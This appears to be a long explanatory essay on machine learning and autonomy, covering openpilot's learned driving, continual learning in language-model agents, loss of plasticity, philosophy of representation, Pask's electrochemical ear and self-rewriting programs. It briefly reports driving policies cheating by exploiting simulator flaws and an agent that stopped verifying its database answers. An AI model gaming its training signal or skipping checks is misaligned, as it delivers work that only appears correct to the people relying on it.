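The company comma.ai sells a device that steers, accelerates and brakes an ordinary car while the driver supervises. Its engineers have been replacing the designed parts of its software, openpilot, with learned ones. Harald Schäfer, the company's head of autonomy, wrote in 2024 that a version able to steer well without being told to stay between lane lines first shipped in March 2021 and became the default in July 2022. In *openpilot 0.10*, the engineers then replaced most uses of the classical planner, which computed the best path from a model of the car's motion, with a learned model.

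A network that only copies recordings of human drivers drifts out of its lane. Its small errors take the car into positions the drivers were rarely in, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The network therefore has to practise in a simulator. The release notes *openpilot 0.11* describe how comma.ai replaced its hand-written simulator with a learned one in 2026. The company first trained a large network on 2.5 million minutes of driving video to predict the next image from the previous images and the car's movement. A much smaller network, the driving policy, then drives through these predicted images while the engineers add disturbances to its steering and speed. Training moves the policy's actions towards those suggested by the large network, which also takes into account what happens a moment later in the video.

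The old simulator could show only small changes in speed, so earlier policies had little practice in adjusting to a suitable speed and did not do it reliably on the motorway. As a sign of improvement, comma.ai reports that users of its test version now prefer the learned speed control to the conventional one, though their preference is weak evidence of safety. The finished policy is also frozen; comma.ai trains it centrally and sends it to users.

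A lower layer still turns the desired path into steering commands. Schäfer wrote that the feedback controllers in this layer cause driving problems, and that the best performance would require controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The company set a public challenge to find better controllers, using a simulator that predicts how a car responds to steering. Tracking errors and jerky movement raise the score, so lower is better, and a PID controller scores about 85.

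A personal blog post, *the last question* (2026), describes a learned controller that scored 42.2 on 5,000 simulated routes, where lower is better. About 30 of those points came from random noise in the simulator, so the controller's own errors were quite small. For months before that, reinforcement learning had made the controller worse than the network it started from, which had learned by imitating the PID rule. The author traced this to errors in the training set-up. One version of the reward left out a factor of 50 on tracking errors, and another scored each steering command against the car's state before the command had taken effect.

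The choice of inputs also mattered. A sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² corresponds to a bend with a radius of about 35 metres at 30 km/h, but about 560 metres at 120 km/h, and the two need very different steering. Adding the road's curvature as an input reduced the imitating network's cost function from 130 to 75. Although the controller learned its mapping, a person worked out which input made the problem easier. The result comes only from simulation, so it does not show that the controller would steer a real car well.

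Schäfer expects openpilot eventually to run reinforcement learning on the device itself, so it can adjust to each car and learn from moments when drivers take over. At present, openpilot adjusts more modestly, by estimating how steering torque relates to sideways acceleration as the car drives. This is adaptive control of the kind described in the previous section.

### What changes in a language-model agent

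A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, carries out the actions in the model's output, such as running a database query, and returns the results to the model as text. The text the model receives at each call is its context, which grows during a task so that the agent can respond to what it has just found. Many agents also save notes, records of earlier attempts, or reusable code (often called skills), which the program can add to the context of a later task. The model's weights usually stay the same throughout.

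*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives this arrangement a formula, which without its subscripts is

U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

The update U takes the weights θ, the stored notes and skills s, and new experience e. It returns the same weights and a changed store s′.

Suppose three of an agent's queries fail on Monday before it discovers that a company's database stores dates as text. If it saves a note, it can write a correct query on Tuesday instead of repeating its mistakes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) explains why developers rarely solve this by retraining the model. Each change to the weights requires training equipment and a new round of safety testing, and may damage the model's existing abilities.

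The note helps the agent handle the next similar case better, as the parameter θ does for the adaptive controller. If something also checks which attempts succeeded and saves only those, the agent has an evaluating loop even though its weights are frozen.

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared saved experience with changes to the weights. The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments. In each environment the agent worked through a series of related tasks. It was scored only on 16 attempts at each task, made before it had learned anything from that task, so the score measured how much earlier tasks had helped.

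The researchers tried two ways of updating the weights. GRPO makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely. SDPO trains the model to respond as it would if it had already seen a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. The saved experience was complete records of earlier attempts. The table gives success rates in per cent for the best selection method, which kept only successful attempts.

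| | Fixing a code repository | Managing files through apps | Simulated laboratory | Repairing database queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights only, SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights only, GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Saved experience only | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Saved experience and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

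Saved experience helped far more than either kind of weight update on its own. The further 2.2-point gain from adding GRPO is less certain, because the two averages have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points and the combination did better in only about two-thirds of the direct comparisons.

The two kinds of learning also changed the agent's behaviour differently. With saved experience, the agent spent less time looking up things it had already met, but on the database tasks it increasingly submitted answers without running a query to check them. When the researchers added GRPO, the agent went back to checking its answers and still did fewer unnecessary lookups elsewhere. These results come from one small model and series of at most 44 tasks, so they don't show what would happen over months of use.

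### Learning every night for a year

In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), Kongsilp tested much longer periods. Small models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did 30 tasks a day, such as buying products in a simulated web shop. Each night, a training program updated them on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulated lives, some lasting a year.

When a model judged its own attempts, its results improved and then declined. Kongsilp also built separate judges that classified the user's reaction. One mistook polite disappointment for approval, as when a user thanked the assistant for trying. Three of the five lives that used this judge collapsed after the first night, because training on a failure teaches the model to repeat it. A more careful judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five lives that used it stayed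 close to the results of a model that learned from the true outcomes. By day 60, the results with this judge were no better than those of a model judging itself, although the lessons included few failures. Kongsilp attributes the decline to a shortage of lessons.

The judge also depends on what the user can observe. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had completed their request. The judge classified their reactions correctly, yet 80 per cent of the accepted lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

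### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Training a neural network on one task can make it worse at another, even when the training data are correct, because the tasks share weights. Suppose a policy limits the throttle to a + b per cent on a dry road and a per cent on snow. Training on dry roads produces a = 40 and b = 40, which gives the right limit of 80. A month of training on snow, where the right limit is 20, then changes a to 20. On the next dry day, the policy allows only 60 per cent. The values a = 20 and b = 60 would have been right for both roads, but training on snow left b unchanged because the snow limit doesn't depend on it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and have known of it since 1989.

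One way to reduce forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones, so that training also corrects errors on the old task. Another is to limit how much the weights change. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites earlier findings that forgetting grows with how far an update moves the model, and that low-rank updates, which train a small set of additional numbers, move it less. In the paper's own experiments, a model could stop giving a fact it had learned while its probabilities still showed a trace of it, which suggests that some forgetting is not complete erasure.

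A network can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn something new. Many networks consist of units that output zero whenever their combined input is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so that this input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. A small change in its weights then makes no difference to the result, so the training rule stops changing them. Researchers call such a unit dormant. *FIRE* (2026) lists dormant units among the signs of lost plasticity, along with weights that grow without limit.

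*On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that earlier work on reinforcement learning found this can happen even when the task stays the same. One reason may be that the target in the Q-learning formula includes the program's own estimates, so the target changes as those estimates change.

The effect can be large. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 2,000 image-sorting tasks, one after another. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last, about what a much simpler linear network achieves. They countered the loss by continually resetting a few little-used units to random values. *FIRE* describes several other kinds of remedy, which partly reset the weights, keep them near their starting values or preserve the variety of features the network computes.

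By late 2026, this work had made learning during use possible over limited periods. Mirtaheri and colleagues measured gains from weight updates over dozens of tasks, and with Kongsilp's best judge of users' reactions, most models performed well for two weeks. Neither result shows that a model can learn safely for months without supervision, and Kongsilp's longer runs suggest that small models cannot. A company that retrains centrally can also manage forgetting more easily, because it can mix old recordings with new ones, test for lost skills and discard a bad update before it reaches any car.

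### Agents that never stop learning

Some tasks have no final solution, so a system that stops learning will eventually do badly. To define these tasks precisely, *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) begins by defining an agent λ as any function that takes a history of actions and observations and gives probabilities for the next action. A basis is any non-empty set of agents. The basis generates λ if λ behaves as though it were switching between members of the set in response to experience.

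The switching may come to an end. The agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history h, there is a member λ_B of the set such that

λ(hh′) = λ_B(hh′) for every possible continuation h′

An agent reaches a basis, which is a set of agents, if from some point on it always behaves like the same member of that set. An agent that the basis generates but that never reaches it is a continual learning agent relative to that basis. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

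Abel and colleagues illustrate the definition with an environment that has ten versions of a task and, at every step, a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching to another version without notice. They compared a Q-learner that kept its learning rate α at 0.1 with one that gradually reduced α to zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the learner that kept adjusting earned more reward, because any policy that suits one version becomes wrong at the next switch. The researchers call this result unsurprising.

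The definition depends heavily on the choice of basis. If the basis contains one agent for every constant throttle opening, a cruise control on an endlessly hilly road never stops switching between them, so it counts as a continual learning agent. If the basis contains every PI rule with fixed gains, the same cruise control is already a member, so it does not count as one. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence, but argue that in practice a system's design suggests a natural basis, such as all possible settings of a network's weights.

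With that basis, a robotaxi stays at a single member between software releases. The company that keeps retraining it keeps switching members, though nobody can observe whether it will do so forever. Whether a language-model agent with frozen weights and growing notes switches depends on the basis. If each member is a setting of the weights that responds to the agent's whole history, including its notes, the agent stays at one member. If each member is a setting of the weights with a fixed set of notes, every useful new note is a switch. People who disagree about whether such an agent learns may therefore have different bases in mind.

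### Dretske on whose representations they are

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that learning could make a representation a system's own. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that this depends on why an internal state came to have its effects.

In one example, a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Some state in its brain occurs when the light is on, but at first this state has no particular effect on the rat's paws. Over many trials, the food strengthens the connection between the state and the pressing, because the state occurs when the light is on and pressing brings food. So the fact that the state indicates the light helps to explain why it now causes the rat to press. Dretske concludes that the state has acquired the function of indicating the light and can therefore be wrong, for example when a reflection sets it off.

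In a cruise control, the speed reading also indicates the car's speed and affects the throttle. But it opens the throttle because an engineer knew what the reading indicated and connected it accordingly, so on Dretske's account the reading gets its role from the engineer. In the snow example, the designer defined the "stuck" state, but experience gave it the role of making the wheels spin.

A learning system can have representations of its own even though its designer chose the reward. Trained animals have them, although the experimenter chose when to give a rat food and the rat did not choose to like it. The reward determines which results count as success, but not which internal states the system will come to use to achieve them through training.

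Training can even recruit states that the designers tried to avoid. According to the notes for *openpilot 0.11*, policies trained in hand-written simulators learned to cheat by using flaws in the simulated images. A state that tracked such a flaw influenced the steering because this had worked in training, even though comma.ai's engineers tried to prevent it. It would be odd to attribute that state's role to the designers. The reply establishes only that the goal came from outside.

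Copying is a harder problem for Dretske's view. He denied that instincts have this kind of meaning for the individual animal, because selection among its ancestors, rather than anything in its own life, produced the connections in its brain. A robotaxi's network is also already trained when it is installed, and the car's own history contributed nothing to it. One can answer that training reshaped this very network because of what its states indicated, and that copying preserves the result, as restoring a backup would. This is a reasonable defence of the view that the network has representations. But the learning then belongs to a line of software copies that began in a data centre, and no more to this car than to any other running a copy.

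### Whether a system that does not learn can be autonomous

Espinosa Leal, Westerlund and Chapman (2019), in *Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning*, hold that an autonomous system must learn from interaction and be able to improve itself. In their view, independence requires exploring the unknown as well as exploiting past data. A neural network trained only on historical data would therefore probably not qualify, and they conclude that no truly autonomous system yet exists. They treat learning as necessary but not sufficient, so a self-tuning cruise control would not qualify either.

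Froese and colleagues found that engineers use the word "autonomous" broadly, and this usage also covers systems that learn nothing while operating. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. Even if the lanes beside it are clear, the software can recognize the danger and turn the car round. If nobody is supervising and nobody wrote a rule for the case, it seems strained to call the manoeuvre mere automation just because the software's weights did not change.

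Severe amnesia poses a similar problem for Espinosa Leal and colleagues' learning requirement. Someone who can no longer form lasting memories of events can still weigh up a situation and decide what to do, and few people would deny that this person acts autonomously. A defender of the requirement can reply that this person draws on decades of earlier learning. But a frozen policy also draws on earlier learning, so a defender who gives this reply no longer requires learning to continue.

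Russell and Norvig's definition ties autonomy to an agent's own percepts. These can include past experience, but for the robotaxi "own" would then have to cover the fleet's recordings and the simulator's images. The robotaxi has considerable autonomy if the whole fleet's experience counts as its own, and much less if only this particular car's experience counts.

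## How a system can change what it is able to represent

The learning traction control in the previous section had two states, "stuck" and "moving". Practice changed what it did in each state but could not add a third. To gain a third state, the system would have had to change how it represents its situation.

### The limit of fixed features

Cariani explains that a trainable classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories by their features, can at best make the distinctions that its features allow. If the designer left out a feature that carries necessary information, no computation on the other features will supply that information. Someone has to notice that the features are inadequate and provide better ones.

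Suppose a car drives first on packed snow and then in deep, loose snow. On both surfaces, the tread of the driven wheels moves at 5 m/s while the car moves at 3 m/s, which is a slip of 0.4. On packed snow the controller should reduce the slip, but in deep snow the car needs it. A controller that measures only wheel speeds receives 5 and 3 in both cases, so it produces the same output, which is wrong on one of the surfaces. This is true whether its rule is a short formula or a network with a billion weights. If 70 per cent of such readings come from packed snow, the best possible rule is right 70 per cent of the time, however much data the system learns from.

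Information theory has a general form of this argument:

I(surface; f(readings)) ≤ I(surface; readings)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and f is any computation. If the readings follow the same pattern on both surfaces, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is too.

In this formula, "readings" has to mean everything the controller has received, including earlier measurements and the results of its own actions. Two surfaces that produce the same measurements at one instant may produce different ones over ten seconds. A system that fails at a task may therefore need a new sensor, or may only need to make better use of the sensors it has.

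### Recoding, hidden causes and new sensors

Recoding puts existing inputs into a more useful form. Suppose a simple skid detector receives two signals. The first is 1 if the driver is steering left and 0 if right. The second is 1 if the car is rotating left and 0 if right. The car is skidding when the two signals differ.

| Steering | Rotation | Steering × rotation | Skidding |
|---|---|---|---|
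| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", or XOR. A detector that multiplies the two signals by weights a and b, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold c cannot learn it. The two skidding cases require both a and b to be greater than c. The first row requires c to be at least 0, so a + b must also be greater than c. The last row contradicts this by requiring a + b to be no greater than c.

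If the detector also receives the product of the two signals, the problem becomes easy. The sum

steering + rotation − 2 × (steering × rotation)

is 1 in the two skidding cases and 0 in the others, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. The product adds no information about the road, since anyone who has the two signals can calculate it. But it makes a distinction available to a detector that could not otherwise have learned it.

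A system can also create a category for a cause that it does not observe. Suppose a car records whether its wheels spin each time it pulls away, and they spin on 20 per cent of starts. The next start has wheel spin 90 per cent of the time after a start with wheel spin, but only 2.5 per cent of the time after a normal start. A program that always predicts a normal start is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If it detects this pattern and creates a stored item that is "on" after wheel spin and "off" after a normal start, it can use that item to predict the next start and be wrong only 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 4 per cent of the time. An engineer might call the item "ice", although the car has no sensor that detects ice.

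The stored item helps only after the wheels have spun once. A new sensor, such as a thermometer aimed at the road, could warn of ice before the first start. A sensor that measures the distance from the car's floor to the ground could distinguish the two kinds of snow in the example, because the wheels sink into loose snow. Unlike the product or the stored item, this measurement gives the system new information.

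### Pask's electrochemical ear

Very few machines have formed a sensor that nobody designed. Gordon Pask, a British researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), built the best-known one in the late 1950s. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, by Bird and Di Paolo, describes how it worked.

Pask put several small platinum electrodes into a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and connected them to a power supply that could deliver only a limited current. Where the current was strongest, iron came out of the solution and formed a thin metal thread. A thread conducts electricity better than the solution does, so current tended to follow the same path again and maintain it. The threads competed for the limited current, and those that carried none dissolved.

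The resulting network had a simple kind of memory. When Pask redistributed the current among the electrodes, a different network slowly began to form. When he restored the original distribution, the first network tended to grow back, and the longer it had been stable, the faster it did so.

Vibration, temperature, acidity and magnetic fields also affect how the threads grow. To train the device to respond to sound, Pask measured its electrical response and rewarded it with more current. The extra current allowed more growth without specifying the threads' shape, so any structure that happened to respond to sound in a rewarded way could keep growing.

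One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his friend Stafford Beer, an operations researcher, hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London to pick up the traffic at dawn. Beer remembered Pask studying the cell and saying it was growing an ear. In 1959 Pask reported further experiments in which a network first responded to a 50 Hz tone and, after more training, could distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* reports that this took about half a day. Pask also reported growing networks that detected magnetism and differences in acidity.

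The evidence for this is thin. Beer published his recollections more than forty years later and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the device. Bird and Di Paolo lack clear information about the experimental details and know of no independent replication. Their account also does not establish how the sound reached the dish. If the microphone sent the dish an electrical signal, the microphone detected the sound and the threads only filtered its output. That would still be impressive, but it would be recoding. The networks that detected magnetism and acidity do not have this problem, but the evidence for them comes from Pask alone.

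### The evolved radio

A better-documented case came about by accident, when Paul Layzell was trying to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency. Bird and colleagues say he wanted one without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. He used a board with about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect transistors in different ways. A genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects candidate designs, set the switches. The computer tested each circuit on the board itself and scored its output.

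Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably but scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. This worked partly because Layzell, who had found it hard to get the search started, also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. The radio signals were also steady enough during each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

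To receive radio, the circuits needed an aerial and an input that drew almost no current. The search found both by connecting the printed metal tracks on the board, which served as the aerial, to an open switch. Layzell had provided the tracks and switches to connect the transistors, and had not intended to build a receiver.

The evolved radio is stronger evidence than Pask's ear that a physical search can find a sensor its designer did not foresee. But the signal only served to raise the circuits' score. The circuits also relied on particular laboratory conditions, and Bird and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits do not always work well elsewhere.

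Few experiments have followed these two. Braccini (2024), in *Metasensor*, reviews later attempts to let robots adapt their sensors and finds that most involve choosing the number, type or position of sensors from a library the designer provides. In one such experiment, artificial evolution used fewer sensors than were available, although there was no penalty for using them all. Braccini proposes adding a layer of many broad sensors and adaptive software, which would reinterpret signals for the robot without changing its own controller. He has not yet tested the idea.

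### Epistemic autonomy

Pask's device illustrates what Cariani calls epistemic autonomy, which a system has when it can choose the nature of its own inputs. An ordinary classifier lacks this autonomy because it can learn which inputs to use but cannot change what they measure. Epistemic autonomy is a matter of degree, since a system may be able to change one sensor slightly or build several new ones.

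Cariani describes four ways in which a system could alter its sensing. The examples in the last column are imaginary.

| Route | How it works | Cariani's example | An example on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthesis | Something new sits between an existing sensor and the world | A Geiger counter, which turns radiation into audible clicks | A filter in front of the camera that makes ice easier to see |
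| Active measurement | The system acts and then measures the result | Poking an object to see whether it moves | Spinning the wheels briefly to find out whether the car speeds up |
| New sensor | The system constructs a detector that it did not have | The immune system's production of new antibodies | A height sensor that the car makes for itself |
| Internal sensing | New internal detectors pick out patterns in a signal that has already entered the system | Groups of nerve cells that come to respond to a particular pattern | A program that learns to recognize the sound of loose snow through an existing microphone |

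Active measurement could solve the problem of the two snow surfaces without new hardware. The controller could briefly increase wheel spin and, if the car goes faster, allow more of it. But the controller would need a way to discover that this test is useful, because otherwise its designer would only have written another rule.

A person still set the goal in each experiment. Pask decided to supply more current when the device responded to sound, and Layzell decided what would raise a circuit's score.

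### Windridge on changing the framework

A system that changes its terms also has to rewrite what it has already recorded in the old ones. Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, expresses this as

R[W] → R′[W′]

R is the representational framework, meaning the terms available to the system, and W is its model of the world in those terms. Ordinary learning changes only W. For example, a robot changes W when it updates a chair's position on its map. If it switches from describing the room as coloured pixels to describing it as objects, it changes R and needs a new W in those terms.

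The two descriptions also have to be about the same things. Windridge writes this requirement as Equiv(R[W], R′[W′]), but it is hard to see how the system could check it. Suppose a robot keeps track of a red cube, a blue cube, a red ball and a blue ball. It then adopts a framework that combines colour and shape into one property and allows only one colour for each shape. The robot can now distinguish only two kinds of thing instead of four. If it had recorded that the blue cube was heavy, it can no longer tell which cube the record is about. A system that cannot connect its old records to its new terms has to start learning from the beginning after each change.

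Windridge's solution is to build new concepts in layers on top of the old ones, which remain in place. A driver uses a detailed description of the road, with distances to the kerb and other cars, and a more abstract one in which roads connect towns. The driver can replan a route without losing track of the kerb. Similarly, a robot that adds a higher-level concept can still locate each object using the older, lower-level description.

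His main example is the concept of a container. A robot begins with a description of the space that things occupy, which it can test by touch. It has already formed the concept of an object, and assumes that two objects cannot be in the same place. While trying random movements, it drops a ball into a cup and finds an exception. It then proposes that some objects are containers.

The robot can test whether an object is a container by trying to put something into it. To test whether "container" is a useful concept, it has to check whether the concept shortens its description of its possible actions. Suppose the robot has ten balls and twenty larger objects, eight of which can hold any of the balls. Without the concept, it has to store 80 exceptions, one for each pairing of a ball with a container, but with the concept it needs only twenty yes-or-no labels and one rule. If only one of the larger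 objects were hollow, the robot would need ten exceptions without the concept and 21 entries with it, so it should drop the concept.

*Representational fluidity in embodied (artificial) cognition*, a later paper by Windridge and Thill, explains how new concepts are connected with action. The robot acquires the concept "container" together with a new action, "put into", which it can carry out through older actions such as grasping and moving its hand. Each action must correspond to one pair of states, before and after, that the robot can tell apart. The robot tries actions, labels each attempt as a success or failure, and trains a classifier on the results. If it can describe the successful outcomes with fewer quantities than before, it adds a new layer and begins exploring at that level. The paper cites two systems, from 2007 and 2009, that built such layers and learned their world models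 much faster as a result.

### What the layers rest on

A system's lowest layer has to stay fixed. A robot can treat its map or its position as uncertain, but Windridge argues that it has to treat as certain which motor command it has just given. If someone secretly swapped its "left" and "right" commands, the robot could not distinguish this from a world that had become its mirror image. He accepts the same limit for a program that explores the web, which can form new subject categories for the pages it visits but cannot alter its basic ability to move from one page to another.

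This makes Windridge's answer reliable but also conservative. The robot can add "container" to "object", but it cannot discover that "object" was a mistake and remove it while keeping what it has learned. Scientists have sometimes done this, as when chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance that was supposed to escape during burning, and reinterpreted the old experiments in terms of oxygen. They could do so partly because the old measurements of weight remained usable. This fits Windridge's view that something has to stay the same, but it also shows that the whole framework does not have to.

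Windridge and Thill go further and argue that a system without a body has no principled way to test a new framework. It could only prefer frameworks that compress its data more, and the greatest compression would reduce every input to a single bit. This seems too strong. A weather program cannot act on the weather, but it can compare its prediction of tomorrow's pressure with the measured value, and a framework that discarded nearly all the data would predict badly. Windridge and Thill anticipate that someone could add a measure of usefulness, but they regard this as a criterion of success rather than a way to show that the framework is false. That distinction is hard to maintain for a system whose task is prediction. Action still helps a great deal, because a system that can act can arrange the test it needs.

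### Programs that form new terms

Gary Drescher's schema mechanism, described in *Made-Up Minds* (1991), formed categories for things it could not currently observe. It controlled a simulated robot with a hand and an eye in a small grid world. Drescher gave it ten basic actions, such as moving the hand or shifting its gaze, and a set of on-or-off items, such as whether the hand was touching something. From experience, the program learned rules of the form "in this situation, this action has this result".

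Some of these rules were unreliable. For example, moving the hand to a certain place produced a sensation of touch only if an object was there. But when such a rule worked once, it usually worked again soon after. As with wheel spin on ice, this suggests that something unobserved stays the same for a while. The program then created what Drescher called a synthetic item, which stood for whatever condition made the rule work. In effect, it now had an item for "there is an object at that place", which could stay on when the robot was neither touching nor looking at the object.

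Other programs invent terms in logic. A predicate is a term that is true or false of things, such as "is the father of". Suppose a program has facts about fathers and mothers and has to define "grandparent". Using only those two predicates, it needs four rules, for a father's father, a father's mother, a mother's father and a mother's mother. If it invents a new predicate p, three rules are enough:

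- p(x, y) if x is the father of y
- p(x, y) if x is the mother of y
- grandparent(x, z) if p(x, y) and p(y, z)

The new predicate means "parent", although the program does not have that word. In 1988 Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine presented CIGOL, an early program of this kind, which proposed new predicates and prompted its user to name them. The user could reject a proposal, so a person helped decide which predicates the program kept.

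DreamCoder, a system Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, builds a library of program parts. The researchers gave it a small set of basic functions and a collection of tasks, such as transforming lists of numbers. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, then looks for fragments that many of the solutions share. A fragment that makes the solutions shorter overall becomes a new function in the library, and later programs can use it as a single step. A neural network learns which functions to try first. The system learned to sort lists this way, using a function it had formed earlier for finding the largest elements. A direct search for the same program using only the original functions would have taken far longer than the age of the universe.

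*VisualPredicator* (2025), a more recent system by Yichao Liang and colleagues, combines invented predicates with a pretrained model that interprets images. The researchers gave a simulated robot ready-made skills, such as picking up a block, and information about the objects in front of it. The system proposes new predicates as short pieces of code, some of which query the pretrained model about the camera image. It keeps the predicates that help it plan and predict when its skills will work. In one task, the robot has to switch on a machine whose button works only when the blocks on two plates balance. Nobody gives the robot a predicate for "balanced", so it has to form one from its failures and successes. In the researchers' tests in five simulated domains, the system learned from less experience than the alternatives and handled new tasks better. But the pretrained model had already learned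 many human concepts from its training data, so the robot was partly selecting from concepts that people had already formed.

All of these systems change what they can readily express and learn, but none gains a new sensor. CIGOL's "parent" and DreamCoder's functions are abbreviations for combinations of terms that were already available. Drescher's synthetic item, by contrast, is not equivalent to any formula over the robot's present sensations. It depends on what happened earlier and stands for something the robot is not sensing.

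### Whether deep networks revise their ontology

A deep network passes its inputs through several layers of units, and training determines what each unit responds to. Even a tiny network can solve the skid problem this way. If one of its inner units computes

h = max(0, steering + rotation − 1)

then h is 1 when both signals are 1, and 0 otherwise. This is the product that the simple detector was missing. No engineer has to supply it, because training can find weights that produce it.

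Larger networks form hierarchies of such features. In image-recognition networks, units in early layers typically respond to edges, and those in later layers to more complex shapes. Windridge and Thill want a robot to have layers like these, and they note that the networks develop them spontaneously and that the learned features transfer readily to other tasks.

Networks can also form representations of things that never appear in their inputs. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Because that alone might show only that the researchers had found their own concept of a board in the data, they also altered the activity that corresponded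 to particular squares. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, which showed that it was using the state of the board to make them. This meets the requirement, drawn from Clancey's argument, for a distinction that the designer did not supply.

Cariani's later *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors* nevertheless places "virtually all trainable machines" among systems that switch between existing alternatives. He says only systems that can construct new hardware, such as additional sensors, can create new alternatives. By this standard, a network that receives only wheel speeds cannot revise its ontology, whatever its inner units come to represent. It also cannot solve the problem of the two kinds of snow.

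But Cariani's own account of internal sensing supports the opposite conclusion. He allows that a group of nerve cells that comes to respond to a new pattern is a new sensing function, even though the eyes and ears have not changed. A network unit that comes to respond to loose snow in a camera image seems to do much the same. Cariani could answer that the nervous system works with continuous physical signals, whereas a digital network receives a fixed set of numbers. The difference matters in principle, but every camera image contains millions of numbers, and the designer anticipated few of the distinctions they contain.

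Training extends a deep network's ontology even though its inputs stay the same, because an ontology includes categories as well as measured quantities. Once the network is frozen, as in a robotaxi, it may combine its existing features in new ways when it encounters an unfamiliar object, but it can't learn new features until it is trained again.

### The designer's space

Someone could object that all these systems still work in a space their designers defined. Drescher chose the items and actions, Liang and colleagues chose the skills, and an engineer chose the camera's resolution. Gomez Ramirez, in *Naturalizing Epistemology for Autonomous Systems*, makes a related point about simple robots that avoid obstacles or follow a straight path. He considers it an illusion to credit such a robot with the concept of an obstacle, because only the programmer has it.

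That argument is convincing when the programmer wrote the rule for avoiding obstacles, but less so when the programmer supplied only the materials from which the system could form a rule. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible states. The engineer who chose that format in a sense defined all of them, but in doing so did not provide a category for gloves or know that one would be useful. Bird and colleagues compare a system's basic elements to the letters of an alphabet. Most learning systems cannot add new letters, but they can form new words that the programmer did not write.

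The objection that fixed receptors rule out new concepts would also apply to people. Evolution determined which wavelengths human eyes can detect, and no child can change this by learning, yet children still form new concepts. So the objection cannot show that a learning system has no concepts of its own. The only part of it that still holds is the classifier argument, which describes a real limit on people too. People overcame that limit by building instruments, because nobody could have discovered radio waves just by thinking harder about what they saw.

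Pask's device and the evolved radio come closest to going beyond the possibilities their designers specified, because the designers chose the chemical solution and the switches but did not list every physical effect these materials might respond to. Bird and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a purely computational process could create new basic elements in the same way. A program inside a closed simulation probably cannot create elements that carry new information about the outside world, because nothing from outside reaches it.

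A program connected to the world has more ways to change what it can represent. Suppose a language-model agent that plans deliveries finds that its estimates are worst on cold mornings. It searches the internet for a service that publishes road temperatures and writes code to fetch them before each plan. The model still receives only text, but some of that text now depends on the temperature of a road, much as the clicks of a Geiger counter depend on radiation. In Cariani's terms, the agent has built itself a prosthesis, even though its designer may never have considered road temperature.

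## How agents rewrite their own code and methods

An adaptive controller changes its parameters by a fixed rule, and each further loop an engineer adds has its own fixed rule. Learning programs have the same limit. Q-learning, for example, changes its table of values but never the formula that updates the table.

Computers store programs in the same memory as data, so a program can read and overwrite its own instructions, including the ones that decide what to overwrite. Improving those instructions may improve every later change. But the program has to identify which changes are improvements, and a bad change can damage the instructions needed to repair it.

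### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a very strict safeguard that lets a program rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for replacement code together with a proof that switching to it would pay. To make such proofs possible, the designer supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own starting code, the known facts about the environment, the cost of each computation, and the goal. A typical goal is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

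u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each time step, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The machine switches only when it has proved that

u(switch now) > u(keep the present program)

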